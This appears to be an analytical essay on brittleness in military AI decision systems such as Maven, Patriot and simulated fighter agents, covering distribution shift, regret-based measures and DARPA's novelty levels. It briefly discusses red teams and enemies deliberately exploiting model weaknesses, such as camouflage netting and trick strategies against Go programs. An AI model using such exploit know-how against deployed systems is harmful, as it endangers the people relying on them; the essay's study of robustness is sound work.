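# Training military AI decision systems on unexpected events and operator feedback to reduce brittleness

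## Military decision systems and the case for training them on surprises

A military decision system is software that recommends or takes an action in an operation, such as naming a target, assigning an aircraft to a mission or proposing a plan. Such software predates the current interest in AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees that developers kept expanding with expert knowledge. In the 1980s, the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched on that mode, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note in *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

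People wrote the rules in those early systems, so people could also read them. For newer systems, engineers supply examples or a simulator, and an optimisation procedure searches for a rule that scores well. This learned rule, called a policy, maps what the system observes to what it does. Usually nobody can work out the policy by reading the finished program.

Learned systems can score well in tests and then fail badly when conditions change, a weakness engineers call brittleness. One proposed defence is to train these systems on rare events, on opponents that search for their weaknesses, and on the corrections that human operators make when the output is wrong. Whether this can work depends on how such systems learn.

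### Three systems and how they learn

The clearest example is software that recognises targets in images. The Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, includes such software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, algorithms trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

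Recognisers of this kind come out of supervised learning. Each training example has two parts, an image x and the correct answer y, which a person has usually supplied. The program guesses, and the training procedure compares the guess with the answer and adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters θ, so that the next guess comes out a little closer. Over n examples, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

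L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where f_θ(x_i) is the guess on the i-th image and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess. The important word is "average". If one type of vehicle appears in one image out of ten thousand, a recogniser that gets it wrong every time loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, and training exerts almost no pressure to correct the fault.

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 percent of the training images show dry ground and 1 percent show snow, and that the recogniser is right 98 percent of the time on dry ground and 30 percent on snow. It would score 97.3 percent on a test with the same mix of images. In a winter campaign where 80 percent of the images show snow, its accuracy would drop to 43.6 percent, although its parameters have not changed. Such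 a difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different.

A tactical agent has no correct answers to copy. Picture a program that flies a fighter in a simulated air battle. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each moment t the agent observes the state of the battle and picks an action according to its policy π. The simulator then returns a new state and a number, the reward r_t, which might be large and positive for a hit, large and negative for a lost aircraft, and slightly negative for fuel burned. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

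J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over millions of simulated battles, actions that tend to lead to high totals become more probable. The training distribution is then whatever the simulator produces, and that includes the behaviour of the simulated enemy. It also depends on the agent, since a policy that never flies low never gathers experience of flying low. Military interest goes beyond cockpits. According to Probasco and colleagues, a NATO research team is studying how reinforcement learning could support decisions, and China's People's Liberation Army has called for proposals for a decision-making model for battalion and company command.

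The newest kind of system is a language model that ranks targets or drafts courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff presents to its commander. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) sketches how one might work. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already on station. The system revises the plan and warns that the available munition has a larger blast radius. An experimental system called COA-GPT drafts courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025)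 examines it from an Italian Army officer's perspective.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. The text itself contains the correct answers, so nobody has to write them. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more selective set of data. Developers may use answers written by specialists, such as staff officers' plans for given missions. They may also ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind, often by reinforcement learning. The US company Scale AI markets a chatbot called Donovan that customers can fine-tune on sensitive or classified government data. The training distribution of such a system combines a vast amount of civilian text that nobody can survey with a small amount of military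 data.

The three kinds of system also differ in how easily people can tell that an output was wrong. Someone can look at an image again to check whether it contains a missile launcher, and a simulated battle ends with a score. A plan has no correct answer to check it against, because its merit depends on what the enemy does next. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, makes the related point that asking whether an AI system is reliable works reasonably well when the system classifies objects or summarises information, but less well when it generates plans or predicts enemy behaviour.

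### Why combat data are scarce

All of these methods need examples, and good ones from war are scarce. Developers of civilian image recognisers can draw on thousands or millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs. *The Battle with Data*, an article in a Marine Corps University publication, points out that military sensors produce unusual data for which no such collection exists, so a force must first set up its own system for gathering and labelling them. The events themselves are also rare. Probasco and colleagues say there are at most hundreds of recorded instances of something like an uprising, and add that adversaries hide their most valuable weapons, which are often already rare.

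The supply of training data is also uneven. An armed force may have a great deal of overhead imagery from satellites and drones but very little of anything else. Driverless-car engineers can go out and record whatever data they lack, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* observes, but an air force cannot send people to photograph an enemy's launchers from the side.

Secrecy further limits the data available for training. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on a classified data set. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to fund government-owned centres. Some data are hard to obtain even with every clearance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two planning jobs, the resupply of artillery ammunition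 and the scheduling of air sorties, and found that individual units held much of the necessary information in slides and home-made spreadsheets. They call access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

The available data describe past wars against particular enemies with particular weapons. In a civilian parallel from Probasco and colleagues, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Enemies have a stronger motive to change their habits than shoppers do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider a system whose developers rewarded it for decisions that followed existing doctrine. It may do badly against irregular tactics, which are "by definition difficult to anticipate in training data".

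Simulation is the obvious way to make up the shortage. It is easiest to trust for missiles, tanks, planes and ships, because engineers understand their mechanics and can test them. Probasco and colleagues are much more doubtful about simulated data on how people and societies make decisions.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

The best-documented system is Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to apply machine learning to drone video. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the present platform in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the platform central to its targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 then did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's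 AI chief as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

Use of Maven grew fastest during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

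Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven with other suppliers' models, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Further changes are likely, because the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt frontier models (the most capable ones on the market) within 30 days of their release. Although a recogniser may stay the same for years, the language model used with it may be replaced within months, and operators have to learn how each new one behaves.

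The institutions are changing too. The office that Stanley headed became the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November, according to the announcement in Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In early December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to the memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months before.

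Other countries publish less. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. For other systems, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rely on journalists and researchers, who have described Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic decision support. These systems differ widely, but all sift intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets.

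Nearly all the official figures on Maven count users, targets or staff hours saved, so they give little information about how often the system is right. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### The argument in four premises

Officials tend to present training on surprises as a programme of work and leave the reasoning implicit. The closest official wording is in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the January 2026 release in which the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself) announced the strategy. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up simulation and its "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" to stay ahead of enemies who use AI. These loops would pass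 results back and forth between simulators, developers and forces in the field. Another project, Swarm Forge, would pair elite units with technologists to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that by August the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of these projects and had made no statement about their status.

Others have proposed different parts of the programme. In 2021 Rena DeHenre, an Air Force officer, called for a military "AI Red Team", in which seasoned operators would attack the service's algorithms as an enemy would (Defense One, 2021). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting decision support software into command centres during real operations, partly to "provide operational feedback to software engineers". Stanley describes a similar existing practice, in which developers release algorithms and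 the operational community then "reconstruct" the process to improve it.

Put together, these proposals rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Brittleness comes from situations that are missing or scarce in training.
2. Developers can foresee, generate or record those situations.
3. Training on them improves behaviour in similar situations, and not only in the ones in the training set.
4. Real engagements stay close enough to the training for the gain to hold.

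If all four are true, training on surprises and corrections makes a decision system less brittle in war.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, holds a version of Premise 1, the claim about what causes brittleness. In her account, AI becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images of one type or from one vantage point, and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which takes its definition of brittle AI from a 2020 report of hers, gives the example of an Air Force targeting algorithm that was thought to be right 90 percent of the time but was right about 25 percent of the time. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) likewise describes military AI in general as strong on data that resemble its training set and unreliable in edge cases and new environments.

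Premise 2 gives three ways to obtain what is missing. Planners can foresee some of it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, tells US forces to assume that jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons will cut their connections in the next major war, and developers could already build each of those into a simulator. Simulators and red teams can generate situations that no planner listed. Operators can record the rest as they work, and each of the three learning methods uses their corrections differently. When an analyst relabels a "launcher" as a fuel truck, the recogniser's developers gain another labelled image. When a pilot takes the controls from a tactical agent, the log records what a person did when the agent was going wrong. When a staff officer rewrites a drafted plan, developers can use the original and the rewrite for fine-tuning, as a pair of worse and better examples.

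Premise 3 concerns generalisation. No list of surprises is complete, so the proposal works only if training on some surprises also improves performance on others. A recogniser trained on snow and smoke should also do better in sleet, and an agent trained on twenty kinds of jamming should cope with a twenty-first.

Premise 4 is as much about the enemy as about the software. Probasco and colleagues warn that learned systems tend to fail in settings "meaningfully different" from their training. Additional training widens the range of familiar settings. The premise is that actual fighting will fall inside that wider range, or near enough to it.

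The argument depends on all four assumptions. If brittleness came mostly from something other than gaps in the data, such as a reward that scored the wrong thing, training on more situations would not fix it. If developers could not obtain the missing situations, they would have nothing to train on. Without generalisation, the system would improve only on the list of known surprises. And if real engagements were very different from anything in training, the system would improve in every test but not in the field. This is arguably the worst of the four outcomes, because the good test results would give commanders a reason to trust the system.

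Each premise can also be only partly true, in which case the fractions multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that situations missing or scarce in the training data cause 80 percent of a system's failures in the field, that developers can obtain the situations behind 80 percent of those failures, that training on those situations would fix 80 percent of the failures they cause, and that 80 percent of those fixes would hold in real engagements. The training would then remove 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, of all failures. If any one of the four figures were 10 percent instead, it would remove about 5 percent.

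## What brittleness is and how to measure it

Testing Premise 1, the claim that brittleness comes from gaps in the training data, requires distinguishing a brittle system from one that is poor in general or faces an unusually hard task. The common definitions don't quite do this because they include no comparison. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, writes that a brittle algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes a rapid fall or collapse in performance once events push a system past its boundaries. Under either definition, a recogniser that does badly in thick fog could count as brittle even if the fog hides the targets from everyone.

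A stricter definition of brittleness is a large loss of performance in conditions absent from training, beyond what the greater difficulty of those conditions explains.

### Drop and regret

P denotes the training conditions and Q the new ones. J_P(π) is the average result of a policy π over situations drawn from P, and J_Q(π) is its average over situations drawn from Q. The result can be accuracy, reward or any other quantity where more is better. The obvious measure of brittleness is the drop in the average result, J_P(π) − J_Q(π).

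The trouble is that the drop mixes the weakness of the policy with the difficulty of Q. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, reproduces figures that pull the two apart. They compare Deep Speech 2, a program that turns speech into text, with human listeners. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the program got 5.15 percent of words wrong and the listeners 5.83 percent. The program's error rate rose to 22.89 percent for speakers with Indian accents and to 21.59 percent for speech in real background noise, which is nearly the same loss. The listeners' error rate rose to 22.15 percent for the accents but only to 11.84 percent in the noise. So the accents were hard for everyone, while the noise exposed a weakness of the program. (Lohn cautions that the program's training data may have included similar accents and noise, in which case neither was really a new condition.)

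Regret takes the difficulty out. It is the gap between a policy's result and the best result that any compared policy achieves in the same conditions:

Regret_Q(π) = J*_Q − J_Q(π)

where J*_Q is that best result. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show with a very small problem why this matters. A program has to guess a number, and its penalty is the squared error. Under the first condition the number is always 0.1. Under the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that even the ideal guess, 0.5, has an average penalty of 0.25. Only two guesses are on offer, 0.3 and 0.6. Both do worst under the second condition, where 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.29 and 0.6 has one of 0.26. A designer who wants the smallest worst-case penalty therefore picks 0.6. But nearly all of that penalty is noise that no guess could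 avoid. Measured by regret, 0.3 is never more than 0.03 behind the better guess, while 0.6 is 0.21 behind it under the first condition.

A system that is mediocre everywhere will have some regret in its training conditions too, so the natural measure of brittleness is the increase:

Regret_Q(π) − Regret_P(π) = (J_P(π) − J_Q(π)) − (J*_P − J*_Q)

The right-hand side is the policy's drop minus the drop in the best available result. In an invented example, a ship recogniser moves into fog and a vehicle recogniser moves to a new camera angle.

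| Accuracy, in percent | Ships, in fog | Vehicles, at a new angle |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, training conditions | 90 | 90 |
| Recogniser, new conditions | 60 | 60 |
| Best compared result, training conditions | 92 | 92 |
| Best compared result, new conditions | 63 | 88 |
| Drop (points) | 30 | 30 |
| Increase in regret (points) | 1 | 26 |

Both recognisers' scores drop by 30 points, but only the vehicle recogniser is brittle. The ship recogniser is about as good in fog as any available alternative.

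The result depends on which policies the tester compares. If they all have the same blind spot, J*_Q is low and none of them looks brittle. Human scores help guard against this. For example, ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2 is a second test set that researchers built to reproduce the original. Most models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Greater difficulty cannot explain the loss, because people do about equally well on both.

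Another approach is to compare a model with what is typical instead of what is best. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among models with no special training for robustness, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They fitted a curve β to this relation and defined a model's effective robustness as

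ρ = acc_Q − β(acc_P)

or how far the model lies above the accuracy that its standard score predicts.

A system can score well on such a measure and still be the worse choice. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent with one whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. They call the first more robust, but an armed force would sensibly field the second, which is more accurate in both conditions. The same thing happens with real models. Models trained to withstand tiny deliberate distortions scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve on a test with neighbouring video frames, but among models of one common design, such training cut accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

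Regret can mislead as well. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two conditions and three candidates. The first candidate has an error of 0 in the first condition and 1 in the second. The second candidate has errors of 0.5 and 0.9. The third has an error just over 0.5 in the first condition and 0.4 in the second. Minimizing worst-case regret selects the second candidate by a tiny margin, although the third is far better in the second condition and almost as good in the first. Testers should therefore report J_Q alongside the regret.

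A more basic difficulty with language models is that it is often unclear whether a given planning problem belongs to P or Q, because their pretraining text is too large to survey.

### Does the loss have to be sudden?

Lohn argues that neural networks mostly do not fail as suddenly as Woods's word "collapse" suggests, and that "brittle" is too harsh a word for them. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the picture, at ten strengths each, and tested five standard networks on them. Performance declined more steeply in some cases than in others, and many small patches hurt it more than one large patch that hid the same area. Overall, he judged the decline gradual and not starkly different from what one would expect of people, but he did not test people on these pictures.

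The design of the experiment makes that conclusion more likely. If a tester increases the blur gradually, accuracy will probably fall gradually, whereas a switch from one sensor to another has no intermediate steps. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial distortions was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural differences between pictures. The definition above requires only a large loss, whether gradual or sudden.

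### Faults that resemble brittleness

Low average accuracy shows up even in the training conditions. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the most lenient target he lists for aviation. The best ImageNet models of 2020 had accuracies in the upper 80s, in percent. Such a model would miss that target even if its accuracy did not drop in new conditions.

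False confidence is a gap between how sure a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives a confidence of 90 percent, it is right 90 percent of the time. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* why false confidence and brittleness often occur together. Training in effect fits a continuous curve through the examples, and the curve also gives answers in the wide gaps between them, where no data constrain it. But a system can have one fault without the other. If accuracy and confidence both fell to 25 percent, the system would be brittle but well calibrated, and an operator would know to check the image. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* accordingly proposes separate metrics for accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different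 data, detection of unfamiliar data and the quality of confidence estimates.

A biased system errs in a consistent direction, and may do so everywhere. For example, a recogniser that mistakes civilian pickup trucks for military vehicles in every theatre, including the one its training images came from, is biased but not brittle.

Vulnerability to attack concerns the worst input an opponent can produce, whereas J_Q is an average. Lohn points out that any car enthusiast can drain the brake fluid from a car, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. He also notes that snow will not change the way it falls to defeat an algorithm. An enemy will adapt to defeat one, which means that in war an attacker creates some of the conditions in Q.

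The last of these faults, a lack of resilience, concerns how performance changes over time. Woods (2015) lists several meanings of "resilience", including rebound, or recovery after a shock. Two agents that lose their data link may finish with the same average score even though one recovered after ten minutes and the other performed slightly worse for the whole mission. A brittle recogniser can be part of a resilient unit if analysts notice the failure and take over quickly.

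### The Air Force recogniser

The targeting algorithm mentioned earlier is the standard military example of brittleness. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was roughly 25 percent accurate on the second sensor's data.

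The 90 percent was the program's confidence in its answers, so subtracting 25 from 90 gives a calibration gap of 65 points, not the drop J_P − J_Q. Simpson said the program had performed well under the original conditions but gave no accuracy figure for them. He also gave no score for a human analyst or a rival program on the overhead images, so nobody can calculate the regret. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the test which of them caused the poor performance.

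Brittleness is still the most likely explanation, because 25 percent is very low and people can often recognise large vehicles from above. But the test firmly establishes only that the system was falsely confident. Simpson's own explanation, "we fed it the wrong training data", is Premise 1. He may well be right, but the published figures do not prove it.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry.

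Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because engineers had written them to cover the many such missiles found around the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its base met them. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training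 had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

This was a distribution shift, although no learning was involved. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, observed that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software detects 99 percent of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (these rates are invented). In a raid with 100 missiles and 100 friendly flights, it would raise 99 correct alarms and almost certainly no false ones. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise about nine correct alarms and four false ones. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, nearly a third of its alarms are wrong. The actual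 share was smaller but still high, as the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war.

The inquiry found that Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This implies that a better policy was available, so the software had avoidable regret in these conditions and was brittle by that measure. By another measure it did well, since the Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Whether J_Q fell depends on how heavily the score weighs the loss of a friendly aircraft against the interception of a missile.

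The case shows that rules written by people can also be brittle, and that a system includes its radios, codes and crew, but it is weak evidence about learned systems. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) draws a direct lesson for learned systems, but its scenes of an AI misidentifying friendly vehicles with 89 or 92 percent confidence are imagined. The accident was also not entirely unexpected. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Better training might have prepared the crew for false alarms, but it would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder.

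### Is missing data the cause?

Gaps in the training data cause some brittleness. Across all their experiments, Taori and colleagues found that only training on more diverse data improved performance on several kinds of natural shift. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* likewise attributes the robustness of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures, to its training data. Enlarging a training set without changing its mix does not change effective robustness. For example, a million more oblique views of a launcher would probably do little to help a system recognize it from overhead.

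More training data cannot help when the sensor does not capture the needed information. For example, a decoy launcher may look identical to a real one in a satellite photograph. If half the launchers are decoys, no amount of training on such photographs will raise accuracy in telling them apart above 50 percent. This is difficulty rather than brittleness, as long as the tester compares only systems that use the same photographs. If the comparison includes a system with a radar that detects the decoys, the photograph-only systems show regret relative to it. The remedy is to add the radar or use a policy that abstains. However, Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that each additional input gives an enemy more ways to deceive the system.

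A wrong objective is a different problem. If the reward for a simulated fighter pilot counts enemy aircraft destroyed but doesn't penalize destroying friendly ones, the agent can train in a million battles crowded with both and never learn to hold its fire. More battles make it better at the wrong task, so the developers have to change the reward before further training is useful.

Minimizing average loss can be the wrong objective because it gives rare situations so little weight. Agarwal and Zhang keep the data as they are and train for the smallest worst-case regret over a set of possible conditions. They guarantee that if no situation becomes more than B times as frequent as it was in training, the worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable value by at most an amount of order B/√n, where n is the number of examples. In the earlier example, snow went from 1 percent of the images to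 80 percent, so B is 80. Keeping the guarantee as tight as it would be without any shift takes 80², or 6,400, times as many examples. Because the guarantee is an upper limit, fewer may be enough in practice. For a situation that never occurred in training, B is infinite and the guarantee gives no bound.

A model can fail to learn the right feature even from plentiful examples, and this cause of brittleness is the most awkward for the proposal. Jatho and Kroll report that models trained on one kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that distortion and gain nothing on any other. Such a model has evidently learned to cope with the distortion without getting better at recognising objects in general. Taori and colleagues found that two models trained on the same 300 million images fell on opposite sides of their curve, one 1.1 points above and the other 0.23 below, a small difference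 that the images cannot explain. Go-playing programs kept losing to trick strategies even after developers retrained them against such tricks.

Sometimes a model fails because it has seen so many examples of a similar case. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was given a well-known riddle, altered to state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model still answered that the surgeon was his mother, the answer to the usual version. Newer models may pass this test, but a planning model that has read many accounts of a classic manoeuvre could make the same kind of mistake in a situation that differs in one decisive detail.

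Cummings attributes brittleness mostly to the way learned vision systems build up patterns from pixels, without the top-down reasoning that lets a driver infer a lane marking under snow. She calls the habit of collecting more examples for each failure "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", since every new sensor or condition requires another large batch. This seems to conflict with her other explanation, an unbalanced set of training images, which suggests that a better mix would solve the problem. The two views are compatible if more data can fix each known gap but cannot stop new ones from appearing. Her claim about reasoning dates from 2021, before language models could discuss a photograph, and needs new tests, but her objection to the amount of data required does not depend on it.

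Developers can often tell these causes apart by retraining the system on many examples from the new conditions and measuring its regret again. If the regret disappears, the cause was missing data. If it remains and people do well with the same images, the problem is the learning method. If people fail too, the problem is probably the sensor. If the system scores well but its users still object to what it does, the developers should check whether the score measures what users want. For the Air Force recogniser, the first step would have been to retrain it on overhead images of several missiles, but *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* mentions no such attempt.

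## Rare, new and hostile events

Premise 2, the claim that developers can foresee, generate or record the situations missing from training, is more plausible for some unexpected events than for others. There are at least three kinds of unexpected event. Rare events, such as a sensor failure during a mission, are of a known type but seldom happen. New events, such as the use of a weapon that works on an unfamiliar principle, are of a type missing from both the training data and the designers' model. Hostile events are those an opponent causes because the system handles them badly.

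A simple sum shows why the difference matters. Let Q(e) be the share of situations in the field that are of kind e, and f_π(e) the chance that policy π fails in them. The overall failure rate is

F(π) = Σ Q(e) f_π(e)

For a rare event, Q(e) is small, but developers know that the term exists and can produce more examples of it. A new event adds a term that nobody has written down. For a hostile event, developers cannot estimate Q(e) from past frequencies, because the enemy raises it wherever f_π(e) is high. As an invented example, a recogniser misses 90 percent of launchers under a certain kind of netting, and one launcher in 1,000 has it. The netting makes the recogniser miss 0.09 percent of all launchers. If the enemy finds out and covers half its launchers, the recogniser misses 45 percent of them all because of the netting.

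The netting in this example was not new. A hostile event can be a rare event that the enemy makes common or a new one that the enemy invents.

### Eight levels of novelty

In 2019 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2019), announced Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme on how AI systems might cope with novelty. "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game," said Ted Senator, the programme's manager. The programme began that November and was to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020).

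DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defines novelties as situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. It lists earlier approaches that had not succeeded at handling novelty, such as retraining driverless cars on many miles of driving that include unanticipated events. That approach is close to the proposal to train AI systems on surprises.

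DARPA gave bidders a prototype hierarchy of novelties and asked them to correct it. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) lists the nine kinds that DARPA first presented: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. A working group from the programme's research teams later settled on eight levels.

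*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies the eight levels to a small simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An AI agent controls a fighter that has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. The paper suggests changes to the mission for each level, and the table gives one example per level.

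| Level | What is new | Change in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A thing without goals | A civilian town or embassy nearby, on which the fighter must not fire |
| 2. Agents | Someone or something with goals | The launchers' missiles fly farther |
| 3. Actions | What another agent can do | A launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | A fixed relation between several things | A sensor breaks and sends the fighter no data |
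| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | A sensor sends the fighter false data |
| 6. Rules | A constraint on everything | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| 7. Goals | Another agent's purpose | A launcher stops defending the store and hunts the fighter |
| 8. Events | A change that no agent directly caused | An enemy fighter appears halfway through |

Some of these placements look arbitrary. A broken sensor counts as a relation if it goes silent and as an interaction if it sends false data. An enemy fighter is a strange example of a change that no agent caused, because it presumably has a pilot who decided to come. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some novelties fit several levels and that the scenario is too simple to offer many meaningful examples of the last three levels.

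The numbers do not rank the levels by difficulty either. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) say that the word "hierarchy" is kept for historical reasons. Their version of the list, from January 2022, replaces "rules" with "environments", as does the one in *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a test bed for physical reasoning. The levels work better as a checklist. The word "interactions" might prompt a designer who has only thought about missiles to consider other kinds of events, but the designer would still have to come up with a specific example, such as false sensor data.

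The checklist should also distinguish new kinds of thing from new examples of an old kind. Molineaux and colleagues do this by excluding "instance" novelty, the appearance of more objects of an existing type. By that rule, a third launcher of a familiar model is not an object-level novelty, and the same should apply to agents. Yet Chadwick and colleagues list additional launchers as an agent-level novelty. An agent that has faced only two launchers may fail against three, but its developers can fix that by adding launchers to the simulator.

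### How the agent fails

In the original Scenario Zero, the missiles' range never changes, and the agent completes its mission without losing the fighter. When the range is increased, the fighter still flies where it was safe before, and a missile shoots it down. The agent does not detect the change, so it sends more aircraft, and the launchers destroy those too. Chadwick and colleagues report no trials or loss figures for this failure, so it is only an illustration.

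The first loss should be judged differently from the later ones. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes regret in the world, which only someone who knows the whole truth can calculate, from regret on the observed data, which compares the agent with the best agent that sees the same things. Before the first shot, the fighter's sensors may give no sign of the longer range, so even a very good agent could lose an aircraft unless it kept a wide margin for error. After the first loss, the agent has evidence, because a missile has hit an aircraft in a place that its model marks as safe. The later losses are therefore avoidable, and better training might prevent them.

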